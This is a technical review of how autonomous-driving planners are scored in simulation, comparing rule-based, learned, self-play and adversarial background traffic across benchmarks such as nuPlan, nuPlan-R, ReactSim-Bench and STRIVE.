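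| Type of planner | Planners | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hybrid (learned, with hand-written rules) | 4 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Learned by imitating humans | 6 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| Learned by reinforcement (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Replayed human | – | −4 | −5 |

On Val14, PDM-Closed falls from 93 to 89 and CaRL from 93 to 90. No planner improves. The averages cover few planners. The rule-based average of −2.0 is the mean of PDM-Closed's 4-point loss and no change for the plain IDM planner.

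Hagedorn and colleagues write that IDM traffic distorts rankings, but their scores show little distortion on the two main sets. Of the 78 pairs formed by the thirteen planners, the rounded scores reverse the order of one on Val14, where both planners are near the bottom of the table, and two on Test14-hard. CaRL's one-point lead over PDM-Closed among SMART cars is also weak evidence of a real difference. If 7% of a planner's runs score zero and the others about 97, chance alone typically moves its average over 1,090 scenes by about three quarters of a point.

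On Test14-hard, CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 8 points in the new traffic, but it already led by 9 among IDM cars, so the new traffic did not create this advantage. The choice of scenes probably enlarged it, since Test14-hard consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed does worst.

### Where the points went

For the best planners, collisions explain little of the loss. CaRL's collision score improves by 0.9 points among SMART cars, and PDM-Closed's falls by only 0.3. Both lose almost 3 points for progress, and CaRL loses another 3.4 for time to collision. All six imitation planners cause more collisions, and their collision scores fall by 2.5 points on average. If SMART is the better guide to real drivers, IDM traffic seems to have inflated these planners' collision scores. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the inflation to IDM cars leaving large gaps and yielding early.

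Progress is a doubtful measure here because it compares the planner with a human who drove in different traffic. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) argue that measures tied to the recording penalise any planner that departs from it, and that this explains part of the changes among learned cars. They tested their own planner on 150 recorded Waymo scenes. It differed from the recorded human by an average of 0.04 percentage points on 16 safety and traffic-law rules, but was 10.1 points worse on two rules that reward closeness to the recording.

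nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't reward closeness to the human's path, so the objection applies only to progress. But progress makes up 5/16 of the weighted average, and too little of it reduces the whole score to zero. A planner that waits sensibly behind a SMART car that has stopped at the roadside can lose points without any loss of safety.

The results by type of scene are also mixed. Ten of the thirteen planners score higher on lane changes among SMART cars, which fits the explanation that SMART cars, unlike IDM cars, respond to vehicles in the next lane. The plain IDM planner gains most, at 9 points. Among IDM cars, neither it nor the surrounding traffic responds to vehicles in the next lane until they cut in. But six of the ten gains are less than 2 points, which means little with at most 100 scenes per type.

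The results for turns give less support to the idea that planners interact better than their old scores suggested. Eight of the thirteen planners improve when starting a right turn, but only four when starting a left turn, and CaRL gets worse at both. The most consistent losses come in a simple situation, when the car ahead is coming to a stop. There, all thirteen planners score between 4 and 26 points lower among SMART cars. Real drivers may well stop less smoothly than cars controlled by an equation, but the learned model could also be stopping its cars in unnatural ways, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

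### Lane changes in dense traffic

The largest changes appear in interPlan, a benchmark that adds extra vehicles to nuPlan scenes. Hagedorn and colleagues used 30 of its lane-change scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities. Each cell below lists the score among IDM cars first, then the score among SMART cars.

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
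| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

At high density, ten of the thirteen planners lose points. CaRL drops from 66 to 29 and falls behind PDM-Closed, so the choice of traffic reverses the order of two leading planners. In one dense scene, CaRL changes lanes abruptly inside an intersection and collides with a SMART-controlled car, as one would expect from a policy that had learned to rely on other cars always braking for it.

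The drop has other possible explanations. CaRL had not been trained among SMART cars, so any unfamiliar traffic might have lowered its score as much. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training it among SMART cars, which would help to test this. If it still scored about 29 after retraining, the scenes would probably be too hard, and they do say that lane changes at this traffic density are often infeasible.

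The samples are also tiny. One scene out of ten can change the average by up to 10 points, so four scenes could account for nearly all of CaRL's loss. Among IDM cars, CaRL scores much higher in dense traffic than in medium traffic, which suggests that chance strongly affects the scores.

A planner does not have to change lanes to score points either. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scores 61 or 62 among IDM cars at every density. A planner that stays in its lane and misses its route can therefore outscore one that tries to change lanes and crashes. That ranking may be right for safety, but it makes the test a poor measure of how well planners change lanes.

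### The human driver who scores 76

The replayed human entry is a check on the test itself: the tested car repeats what the human driver did in the recording. On Val14, it scores 94 among replayed cars, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars. Because the tested car drives identically in all three cases, the whole difference comes from the other vehicles.

Jaeger and colleagues break down the first two of these results into component scores. When IDM cars replace the recorded ones, the human's collision score drops from 98.8 to 85.6 and the time-to-collision score from 94 to 80. The other components stay the same. nuPlan therefore scores the human as at fault for a collision that did not happen on the road in about 13 more scenes out of every 100.

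The tested car now replays a human's recorded drive, so it cannot react to the cars around it. Suppose an IDM car ahead sets off from a traffic light two seconds later than the real car did. The tested car still sets off at the recorded moment and drives into the back of it. nuPlan counts this as an at-fault collision, although a human driver would have waited.

The score of 80 therefore does not measure how well people drive among IDM cars, and CaRL's 93 does not show that it drives better than a human. Adding the 14 points that the human lost to the planners' scores would not correct them, because a planner that responds to the cars around it avoids many of these collisions. The result does show that a manoeuvre that was safe in real traffic can fail in simulation because the simulated cars are in different places. This error probably affects planners that closely imitate humans the most.

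The further drop from 80 to 76 is awkward for the claim that SMART is more realistic. Hagedorn and colleagues report that over eight seconds SMART's predictions average 0.75 metres from the recorded positions, against 9.6 metres for the IDM. If SMART cars had stayed that close to the recording during the tests, the replayed human would have met nearly the same traffic as in the original drive and should have scored close to 94. They evidently strayed much further, so the 0.75-metre average cannot apply to the traffic that the planners faced. This doesn't make the SMART cars unrealistic, since a real driver might also have set off later or chosen another lane.

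### nuPlan-R, with different winners

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaced the IDM cars, but with a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise in place of the cars' future positions and removes the noise in steps until plausible paths remain. The nuPlan-R model updates these paths ten times a second as the tested car moves.

The simulator ranks the surrounding vehicles by how close they are to the tested car, how much their speed differs from its own, and how far their direction crosses its path of travel. A fixed number of the highest-ranked vehicles react according to the model, and the rest replay the recording.

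Both groups tested several of the same planners on Test14-hard. Their scores agree to within about one point with IDM traffic, so their versions of the planners and scenes must be nearly identical. Their results differ widely with learned traffic.

| Tested driver | IDM (Hagedorn) | SMART | IDM (Peng) | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
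| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
| Replayed human | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The rule-based and hybrid planners lose points in both kinds of learned traffic. The three imitation planners (Diffusion Planner, PlanTF and GC-PGP) lose points among SMART cars but gain points among the diffusion-driven cars of nuPlan-R. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by 8 in nuPlan-R, so the choice between them depends on which learned traffic the evaluator trusts.

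Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer because it brings out the strengths of learned planners, but the same scores would also result if their traffic stayed closer to the recording. The replayed human scores 94 in their traffic on Test14-random, their easier set of scenes, compared with 76 among IDM cars. One would expect a score of about 94 if the other cars mostly did what they did in reality.

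Scores from ordinary replay support the same conclusion. *MDG* (2025) lists replay scores of 90.1 for PDM-Closed, 89.2 for Diffusion Planner and 70.4 for the IDM planner, on what appear to be the same easier scenes. In nuPlan-R, all three score within a point of their replay results, at 90.6, 88.5 and 70.8, whereas Diffusion Planner scores only 83 among IDM cars.

Imitation planners have an advantage when traffic resembles the recording, because they learned from such recordings and tend to drive where the human drove. So the diffusion-driven cars may be realistic, or nuPlan-R may have brought back much of replay's bias towards human-like driving. One could find out by testing a planner that drives safely but unlike the recorded human, and checking whether the cars around it respond as people would.

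Peng and colleagues compared their traffic with recordings by measuring how often cars came within a given time of colliding. By that measure, their traffic was about four times closer to the recordings than the IDM's. However, their traffic includes replayed vehicles, which necessarily match the recordings.

### How lifelike is SMART?

Hagedorn and colleagues base their case on a realism score from a Waymo competition for simulated traffic, in which SMART gets 0.76 and the IDM 0.62. SMART's lead is smaller, 0.80 to 0.72, for interactions between vehicles, the feature that matters most in these tests, and the two tie at 0.48 for speed and acceleration. The largest gap, 0.86 to 0.56, is in how well the cars keep to the road layout.

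These figures also describe a different version of the model. *SMART* (2024) reports the 0.76 for a version tested on Waymo's recordings. Hagedorn and colleagues trained theirs on nuPlan's recordings, always took the most likely fragment, and did not measure the realism score of that version. Even a high average score would not guarantee sensible reactions to an unusual planner, and learned cars sometimes fail to react at all.

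Shared training data may also have inflated the imitation planners' scores in SMART traffic. SMART and these planners all trained on nuPlan recordings from the same four cities, so each may behave much like the drivers in the other's training data. On Val14, the imitation planners still lost the most points when tested with SMART, though they may have lost fewer than they would among drivers from another city. On Test14-hard, where they lost the least, the shared data could have contributed to the result.

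The IDM test has a similar problem, since PDM-Closed and the plain IDM planner use the same equation as the traffic. Sharing it did not clearly help them. On Val14, the IDM planner scores 77 in both kinds of traffic, because two cars that ignore their neighbours interact badly.

Neither group compared its scores with real-world driving, so their results do not show which ranking is right. A benchmark can at least show how much a planner's score depends on the drivers around it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners separately among aggressive, normal and cautious cars, and among a mixture of all three. A planner that does well only among cautious cars probably relies on other drivers to yield.

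## Learned traffic: realistic models that react poorly to an unfamiliar driver

The realism score that Hagedorn and colleagues cited for SMART comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It measures how closely simulated drivers resemble recorded ones, not whether they react sensibly to an unfamiliar planner.

### How the challenge scores realism

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated cars that give way, unlike replayed cars, but less readily than IDM cars, which they consider too accommodating.

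A competing model receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The organisers measure nine features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For each feature, they build a histogram from the 32 simulations and read off the probability of the recorded value. If a car did not collide in the recording but collides in 8 of the 32 simulations, the recorded outcome has a probability of 24/32, so the model scores 0.75 for that car's collisions. The final score is a weighted average over the features. Collisions and road departures together account for half the weight, according to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

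This method also rewards a model for copying errors in the data. In 5,000 recorded scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and attributed both to labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, would score only 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

For planner tests, a bigger problem is that the competing model also drives the test car. The current rules, in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, score that car, like all the others, by how well it imitates the recording. The test car and the traffic must choose each move independently, given everything that has happened so far, so that the traffic model could in principle work with new driving software. But entrants can use one network for both, as Waymo does in some of its own baselines. Each side then tends to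 behave as the other's model predicts. If the test car merges only when the model's other cars would make room, the test doesn't show whether those cars would brake for a driver who forced a way in. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing the entries with planners that the entrants do not control.

### When the model no longer drives the test car

In *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the test car follows a fixed path that differs from the recording, and the traffic model controls only the other road users.

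To find suitable paths, they picked nuPlan scenes with other vehicles nearby and ran Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, 16 times in each. They withheld its route and added randomness so that it would propose different manoeuvres. Automatic rules discarded paths that stayed near the recording, left the road, required impossible motion, hardly affected anyone or ran into slow or stationary vehicles. Human reviewers then checked the rest and kept at most one path per scene.

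This left 2,636 scenes. In 937, the test car follows roughly the recorded route but at a different speed, or stops. In 900, it shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes or merging at a different place. In the other 799, it heads in a different direction, for example by turning another way at a junction. If the other cars replay their recorded movements, at least one collides with the test car in 83.46% of the scenes, so most scenes require the other cars to react.

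Zhang and colleagues tested six learned models trained on nuPlan recordings. The table gives the test car's collisions per scene, counting only those where the other vehicle is at fault. The last column gives the average distance between simulated and recorded positions when the model drives every vehicle.

| Traffic | Model also drives the test car | Test car on its own path | Distance from recording |
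|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.9829 | – |
| CTG | 0.2527 | 0.6195 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.0819 | 0.2276 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.0781 | 0.1457 | 2.55 m |
| CATK | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 0.80 m |
| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 0.83 m |

With SMART, collisions over the 2,636 scenes rise from 33 to about 374 when the test car takes its own path. With CATK, a version of SMART trained further on its own simulated drives, they rise from about 25 to 376.

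The loss of coordination explains only part of this increase, because the situations are also harder. Zhang and colleagues chose the paths because they create conflicts, and a model driving the test car itself would seldom create so many conflicts. Compared with replay, SMART still prevents about 86% of the collisions.

### Why better realism did not bring better reactions

CATK stays slightly closer to the recordings than SMART but reacts no better. It has 0.0007 more collisions per scene, or about two more in the whole benchmark, so the two models are effectively tied. The clearest mismatch between realism and reactions is MTR, which strays furthest from the recordings but collides much less than CTG and VBD. Realism is relevant, since the three models that stay closest to the recordings also have the fewest collisions, but it doesn't reliably predict how a model will react.

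A model can imitate recordings well without learning how drivers react to one another. A driver's own speed, lane and destination are usually enough to predict the next second of movement, so the model may give little weight to nearby cars. As Rahmani and colleagues pointed out, recordings also do not show how drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

In one of the benchmark's merging scenes, the test car leaves a ramp earlier than the recorded car did, so the car behind has to yield. When CTG controls the car behind, it stays close to its recorded movement and hits the test car. CATK's car slows down too little and also hits it, and only TrajTok's car brakes in time.

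Reactions also depend on how often the model replans. A traffic model can plan several steps and carry them out before it processes the scene again. At 15 m/s, a car that replans twice a second can travel 7.5 metres before it responds to something new, and one that replans every two seconds can travel 30 metres. In ReactSim-Bench, replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions. But frequent replanning also lets errors build up, because each new plan continues from the model's own imperfect output. One baseline in the Waymo challenge had a realism score of 0.34 when it replanned ten times a second and 0.58 when it replanned twice a second. A developer who tunes a model for realism score may therefore choose a setting that makes the cars slower to react.

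Some of the successful reactions may also be unrealistic. SMART's cars exceeded the benchmark's limit of 6 m/s² for acceleration or braking in 9.7% of their time steps, compared with 0.2% for the recorded cars. This may come from jitter where one motion fragment joins the next, or from some cars braking harder than a real driver would to avoid collisions.

### Which way a planner's score moves

Measured safety is too low when simulated traffic fails to brake and too high when it gives way too readily. How much a failure to brake lowers the planner's score depends on the benchmark's rule about fault. If the tested car is halfway through a lane change when the front of another car hits its side, the other car is at fault under ReactSim-Bench's rule, but the tested car is at fault under NAVSIM's. A planner can lose points even when it is not at fault. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, any collision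 ends the run, and the run scores zero if the tested car has not yet reached its goal.

The choice of learned traffic can affect a planner's measured collision rate more than the choice of planner does. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested one rule-based and one learned planner on nuPlan in two kinds of learned traffic, AutoWorld's own and that of an earlier model called Nexus. The rule-based planner collided in 34.5% of cases in Nexus traffic and 10.5% in AutoWorld traffic. The learned planner's rates were 38.3% and 13.1%. Changing the traffic moved the collision rate by about 25 percentage points, while changing the planner moved it by 3 or 4. The rule-based planner collided less often in both kinds of traffic. Neither traffic model gives a believable absolute rate, since even AutoWorld's simulated cars hit one another at a rate of 9% to 11%.

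Attempts to fix clumsy traffic can make the other cars too good at avoiding collisions. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, checks each predicted movement of the surrounding cars before carrying it out. If the movement would cause a collision, a conventional planner can take over that car. This removes many artificial crashes, but real drivers sometimes fail to brake. If the safeguard works every time, a planner under test that depends on other drivers' quick reactions will look safer than it is. Montali and colleagues warn about a similar practice in the Waymo challenge, where some entrants discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Some of those collisions may have been the test car's fault.

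ReactSim-Bench counts collisions but does not penalise needless braking, so it would not detect this kind of inflation. If every background car stopped at the slightest conflict, the traffic would get a nearly perfect collision count.

Another limitation is that the test car follows a fixed path whatever other drivers do. Drivers who want the same gap usually adjust to each other, so the benchmark may count collisions that a responsive planner would have avoided. The paths also all come from Diffusion Planner, which learned to drive by imitating people. Planners that learned by trial and error may behave more strangely, and the traffic models may react to them less well.

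Most importantly, nobody knows what real drivers would have done in these 2,636 scenes, because the test car's manoeuvres never happened. The reviewers judged that the other cars could avoid a collision, but people might not always do so. SMART's 0.14 collisions per scene may therefore be far above the human figure or fairly close to it. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates driving videos, has the same problem. It reports which videos people preferred when the test car departed from the recording, but opinions about what looks plausible are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real drivers.

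### Drivers that learn from copies of themselves

Simulated drivers are useful only if they behave as the test's designer intends. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) argues that unreliable agents crash too often in ordinary scenes and too rarely in stress tests.

These errors can make a planner look either more dangerous or safer than it is. Suppose a planner causes 5 collisions in 1,000 ordinary runs and clumsy background drivers cause 40 more. An engineer then has to examine 45 collisions to find the 5 that the planner caused, and a simple collision count makes the planner look nine times as dangerous as it is. Now suppose a stress test requires background drivers to cut in sharply in each of 1,000 runs. If they do so in only 500, the planner faces half as many emergencies and may appear twice as safe.

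Cornelisse and colleagues address this problem with self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene and learn by trial and error. Each copy gets a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. At first the copies drive almost at random, so the policy gets practice with behaviour that recordings rarely contain. With a policy trained for a day on one graphics processor, an average of 0.44% of the cars in each scene collided across 10,000 new scenes. The best entries in the 2024 Waymo challenge had a collision rate of about 4%.

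This comparison favours self-play. The self-play agents knew their destinations, and their training penalised collisions directly, whereas models in the challenge had to match the recordings. Since about 4% of recorded trajectories contain a collision, usually a false one, a perfect imitation would collide about as often as the best entries did. The self-play agents also crash far more often than people do, roughly once every 10 kilometres, compared with about once every 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco.

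Copies of a policy can avoid crashing into each other without driving like people. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads. They staged 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. Training did not reward obeying such lines, and the copies had evidently found another way to settle who goes first.

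As background traffic, these cars would distort a test in both directions. A planner could often pull out of a side road without giving way and face no consequence. One that relied on its right of way on the main road would often find a car in its path. The policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing a red light's stop line by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. When a pedestrian was already walking over a crosswalk, it drove across in front of them in 15% of cases.

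The results in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* suggest that planners do better among cars that share their conventions. The table shows scores out of 100 in 1,000 Waymo scenes with a lot of interaction. The hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed until all of PDM-Closed's options fail, then switches to the self-play policy.

| Planner under test | Among IDM cars | Among self-play cars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
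| IDM | 15.1 | 20.6 | 5.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 5.1 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| Self-play policy | 45.1 | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| Hybrid | 57.1 | 74.0 | 16.9 |

All five planners score higher in self-play traffic than in IDM traffic, but the two that contain the self-play policy gain about ten points more than the other three. The planners' ranking is the same in both kinds of traffic here, but it changes in a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, where PDM-Closed leads the self-play policy by 6 points among IDM cars and trails it by 3 among aggressive self-play cars.

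These scores depend on more than safety, because a planner that fails to reach its goal gets zero. In the interactive scenes, PDM-Closed scores 21 among aggressive cars but only 8 among cautious ones. Cautious cars are unlikely to be more dangerous, so they probably lower the score by blocking the road until time runs out.

### Half an hour of human driving

Human recordings can pull self-play back towards human conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small model, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained a policy by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from the anchor:

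total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor ‖ policy)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the policy rarely does what the anchor often does. Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. If the policy waits with probability 0.8, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If the policy waits with probability only 0.01, D is about 3.8. The penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches during self-play, including ones that are not in the recordings.

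Among replayed cars, the policy trained by pure self-play caused collisions in 2.1% of 10,000 new scenes. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the rate fell to 0.7%, and with three hours to 0.6%. The remaining collisions were also milder, and the share in which a car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour on impact fell from 23% to 2%. The pure self-play policy drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, while the anchored policy kept larger distances and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. However, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to between 1.2% and 1.4%.

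The score on the Waymo realism measure rose from 0.680 to 0.725. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored higher, at 0.755, but here too the more realistic model was less safe. It had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the anchored policy's rate.

These experiments do not show how well the anchored policy would work as background traffic for a different planner, because the cars around it replayed recordings, followed the IDM or were copies of the policy itself. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the results carry over to real roads.

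In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used self-play agents as background traffic, anchored to a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The agents are small and simulate about nine times as many scenes per second as SMART. They scored 38 planners among replayed cars, among CATK cars and among their own agents. The scores among their agents correlated less with the replay scores than the CATK scores did, especially for collisions. They interpret this as a sign that their agents react more than CATK cars do.

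That interpretation is plausible, since replayed cars do not react at all, but erratic agents would also lower the correlation. A better check would be to examine the collisions that disappear when the agents replace replayed cars. If most are rear-end collisions that a following driver could easily have prevented, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with AETHER, the agents are probably correcting an error caused by replay. If the tested planner caused many of them, the agents may be giving way too readily.

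## Agents trained to make the policy fail, in traffic and in Go

Designers of replayed, rule-based and learned traffic usually want the other cars to behave roughly as people do. To create adversarial agents, engineers instead freeze the policy under test, so that it stops learning, and train the background agents to make it fail.

In the notation of the opening section, the search looks for the behaviour b that maximises

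F(π, b) − λ × U(b)

where U(b) measures how unnatural the behaviour is and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If λ is zero and the search covers everything real people do, a perfect search can never return a failure rate below the real one, F(π, b\*). Read as an estimate of real use, the result therefore deflates measured safety by design. The penalty limits how far the agents can depart from real behaviour.

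### What the penalty changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, trained three cars to stop a fourth from changing lanes. The tested car has 30 seconds and 300 metres to move one lane to the left. The cars around it can accelerate and brake but not steer, and they share the reward

r_adv = −r_ego + β × r_rule

The tested car's own reward, r_ego, is 100 for a completed lane change, −50 for a collision and a small amount for speed at other times. The term r_rule is −50 when an adversary breaks a traffic rule and 0 otherwise.

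Without the speed term, the adversaries lose 100 points for a completed lane change and gain 50 for a collision in which they broke no rule. If ramming the tested car counts as one violation, it earns them 50 − 50β, which is 0 at the default β = 1 but 45 at β = 0.1. With the weaker penalty, the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the tested car, even though it would be to blame for the crash. The crash rate fell as β rose, so it depends partly on the value of β that the engineer picks.

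Chen and colleagues tested two lane-changing policies, one hand-written to wait for a sufficient gap and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Among ordinary IDM cars, both completed more than 99% of their lane changes. The researchers then trained 100 adversaries against each policy. Under attack, the learned policy crashed in 90.6% of runs. The hand-written one avoided a crash in most runs but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, because the other cars boxed it in. The test in ordinary traffic had not revealed these different failures. The learned policy had trained only in that traffic, and the attacks led it into situations it had never encountered.

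A penalty for breaking traffic rules also excludes some real dangers, such as drivers running red lights, which happened in one of the fatal crashes that Waymo reconstructed. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, instead reward adversaries for resembling a model trained to imitate recorded drivers. They warn that a search without such a reward produces bizarre crashes and misleading safety reports. Their approach permits common traffic violations. But recordings contain hardly any crashes, so an imitation model is least reliable for the moments just before one.

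In cooperative games, an unrestricted adversary can make the team fail by refusing to cooperate, which reveals nothing about its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with at least some partner. In a simulated kitchen, this method showed that the tested cook relies on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. A partner who moves differently, as a well-meaning person might, can bring both cooks to a standstill.

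### How STRIVE searches for plausible crashes

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) built the naturalness penalty into a traffic model in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Their method, STRIVE, uses a neural network that represents each car's possible future path as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, which it can decode back into a path. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different path that still looks like driving. The model also assigns a probability to each list, given the road and the cars' recent movements.

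The search starts with an eight-second scene from the nuScenes recordings and keeps the first two seconds fixed. In each of 200 rounds, STRIVE decodes the latent vectors into paths for the other cars, runs the planner among them, and then adjusts the vectors to bring some car closer to the planner. The search penalizes improbable paths, departures from the recording, collisions among the other cars and driving off the road.

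STRIVE does not choose the attacker in advance. It gives each car i at each moment t a weight that depends on its distance d from the tested car:

δ(i, t) = exp(−d(i, t)) / Σ exp(−d)

The sum runs over all cars and moments. Suppose only two cars at one moment matter, one 2 metres away and the other 6. Their weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02, so nearly all the pressure to collide falls on the nearer car.

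The same weights relax the penalty for improbable driving. In this example, it is about 43 times weaker for the nearer car than for the other. Rempe and colleagues did this because the traffic model had learned from recordings without collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard for any car to hit the planner. As a result, STRIVE allows the car that causes the crash to drive much less naturally than the bystanders.

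The learned model still helps make the attacker's driving more plausible. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that directly adjusts one car's acceleration and steering, on 139 scenes in which both methods caused a crash. With STRIVE, the attacker's acceleration averaged 0.98 m/s² and it left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 2.00 m/s² and 17% for the direct search.

### Crashes with and without a way out

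A planner caught between several cars may have no way to avoid a crash. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation, which keeps the other cars on their attacking paths and searches for a plausible path on which the tested car hits nothing. Rempe and colleagues call a scene solvable if this search succeeds and discard it otherwise.

The attack targeted a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, in just under 500 scenes chosen because a collision seemed achievable. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% after the attack, and 86.8% of the crashes after the attack were solvable. When the tested car instead repeated the recorded human's path, 43.7% of the attacks succeeded and 82.4% of the resulting crashes were solvable.

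Rempe and colleagues also removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed. Multiplying the crash rate by the solvable share gives the number of crashes of each kind per 1,000 attacked scenes.

| Version of the search | Crashes | Way out found | No way out found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRIVE | 274 | 238 | 36 |
| No penalty for improbable driving | 272 | 228 | 44 |
| No penalty for hitting others or leaving the road | 380 | 312 | 68 |
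| Every car attacks at every moment | 459 | 267 | 192 |

When every car attacked, there were 185 more crashes per 1,000 scenes than with full STRIVE, but the second search found an escape for only 29 of them. A developer who saw only the crash rate would conclude that the stronger attack had exposed far more weaknesses in the planner. In the 33 scenes where all six versions of the search caused a crash, the crash was also solvable less often when every car attacked (19 scenes) than with full STRIVE (29 scenes).

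The solvable share is a rough guide to what a driver could have avoided. The second search has access to every car's future path, whereas a driver must react as events unfold, so some of the solvable crashes may have been unavoidable in practice. The search can also miss ways to avoid a crash. Rempe and colleagues tried many planner settings, and on average 11.8% of them avoided the crash in scenes without a known solution, compared with 29.8% in solvable scenes. The label therefore separates harder scenes from easier ones, but some crashes in the last column were avoidable.

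The solvable share also depends on which attackers the search allows. STRIVE gives no weight to cars behind the tested car, to discourage malicious rear-end collisions. Some rear-end collisions still occur, for example when a car in front brakes, the tested car brakes too, and a third car hits it from behind. Rear-end crashes were the type least often solvable, so an adversary free to attack from behind would probably lower the share.

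An unavoidable crash can be realistic, since a real driver can run into a stationary car that has nowhere to go. Removing such crashes makes sense for finding faults in the planner, but an estimate of how often its passengers will be in a crash must include them.

Testing a policy against adversaries of adjustable strength shows more than a single crash rate does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, saved an adversary at different stages of its training and used the copies to build a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the adversary changes speed smoothly and hardly affects the tested car. At 0.5, it cuts in and brakes sharply, and at 0.8 it keeps blocking the tested car until they collide. Yang, Wang and colleagues take a collision at full difficulty as confirmation that the extreme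 behaviour is reasonable. But an adversary that leaves the tested car no escape would also cause one, so each level of difficulty needs a check like STRIVE's.

### Safer under attack, less safe in ordinary traffic

A car that crashed in 27.4% of all eight-second scenes would crash about once every half-minute of driving. Chen and colleagues cite a United States rate for 2018 of one police-reported crash per 480,000 miles. The 27.4% is obviously not a crash rate for real roads, but developers who use attacks to choose between planners can confuse the two kinds of rate in a subtler way.

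Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner first on ordinary scenes and then on a mix of ordinary scenes and attacks. The table shows the share of new scenes in which each version crashed.

| Version of the planner | Ordinary scenes | Attack scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous moments | 4.6% | 54.3% |

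The version tuned on both kinds of scene looks much safer under attack but does worse in ordinary traffic. If p is the share of real scenes that resemble the attacks, the overall crash rates of the first two versions are equal when

4.6(1 − p) + 68.6p = 6.0(1 − p) + 51.4p

which gives p ≈ 0.075. The retuned planner is the safer choice only if more than about one scene in 13 resembles an attack. At one in 100, it would crash in 6.5% of scenes and the original in 5.2%. The attack results alone cannot settle which planner to choose, because they do not include p. Estimating it requires weighting each attack by how often real drivers behave that way.

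The crash rates in ordinary scenes are also too high, because the other cars replay their recorded movements and can't brake in response to the planner. Even with the best settings chosen separately for each scene, the planner crashed in 3.2% of them. The break-even share would be different if the other cars could brake.

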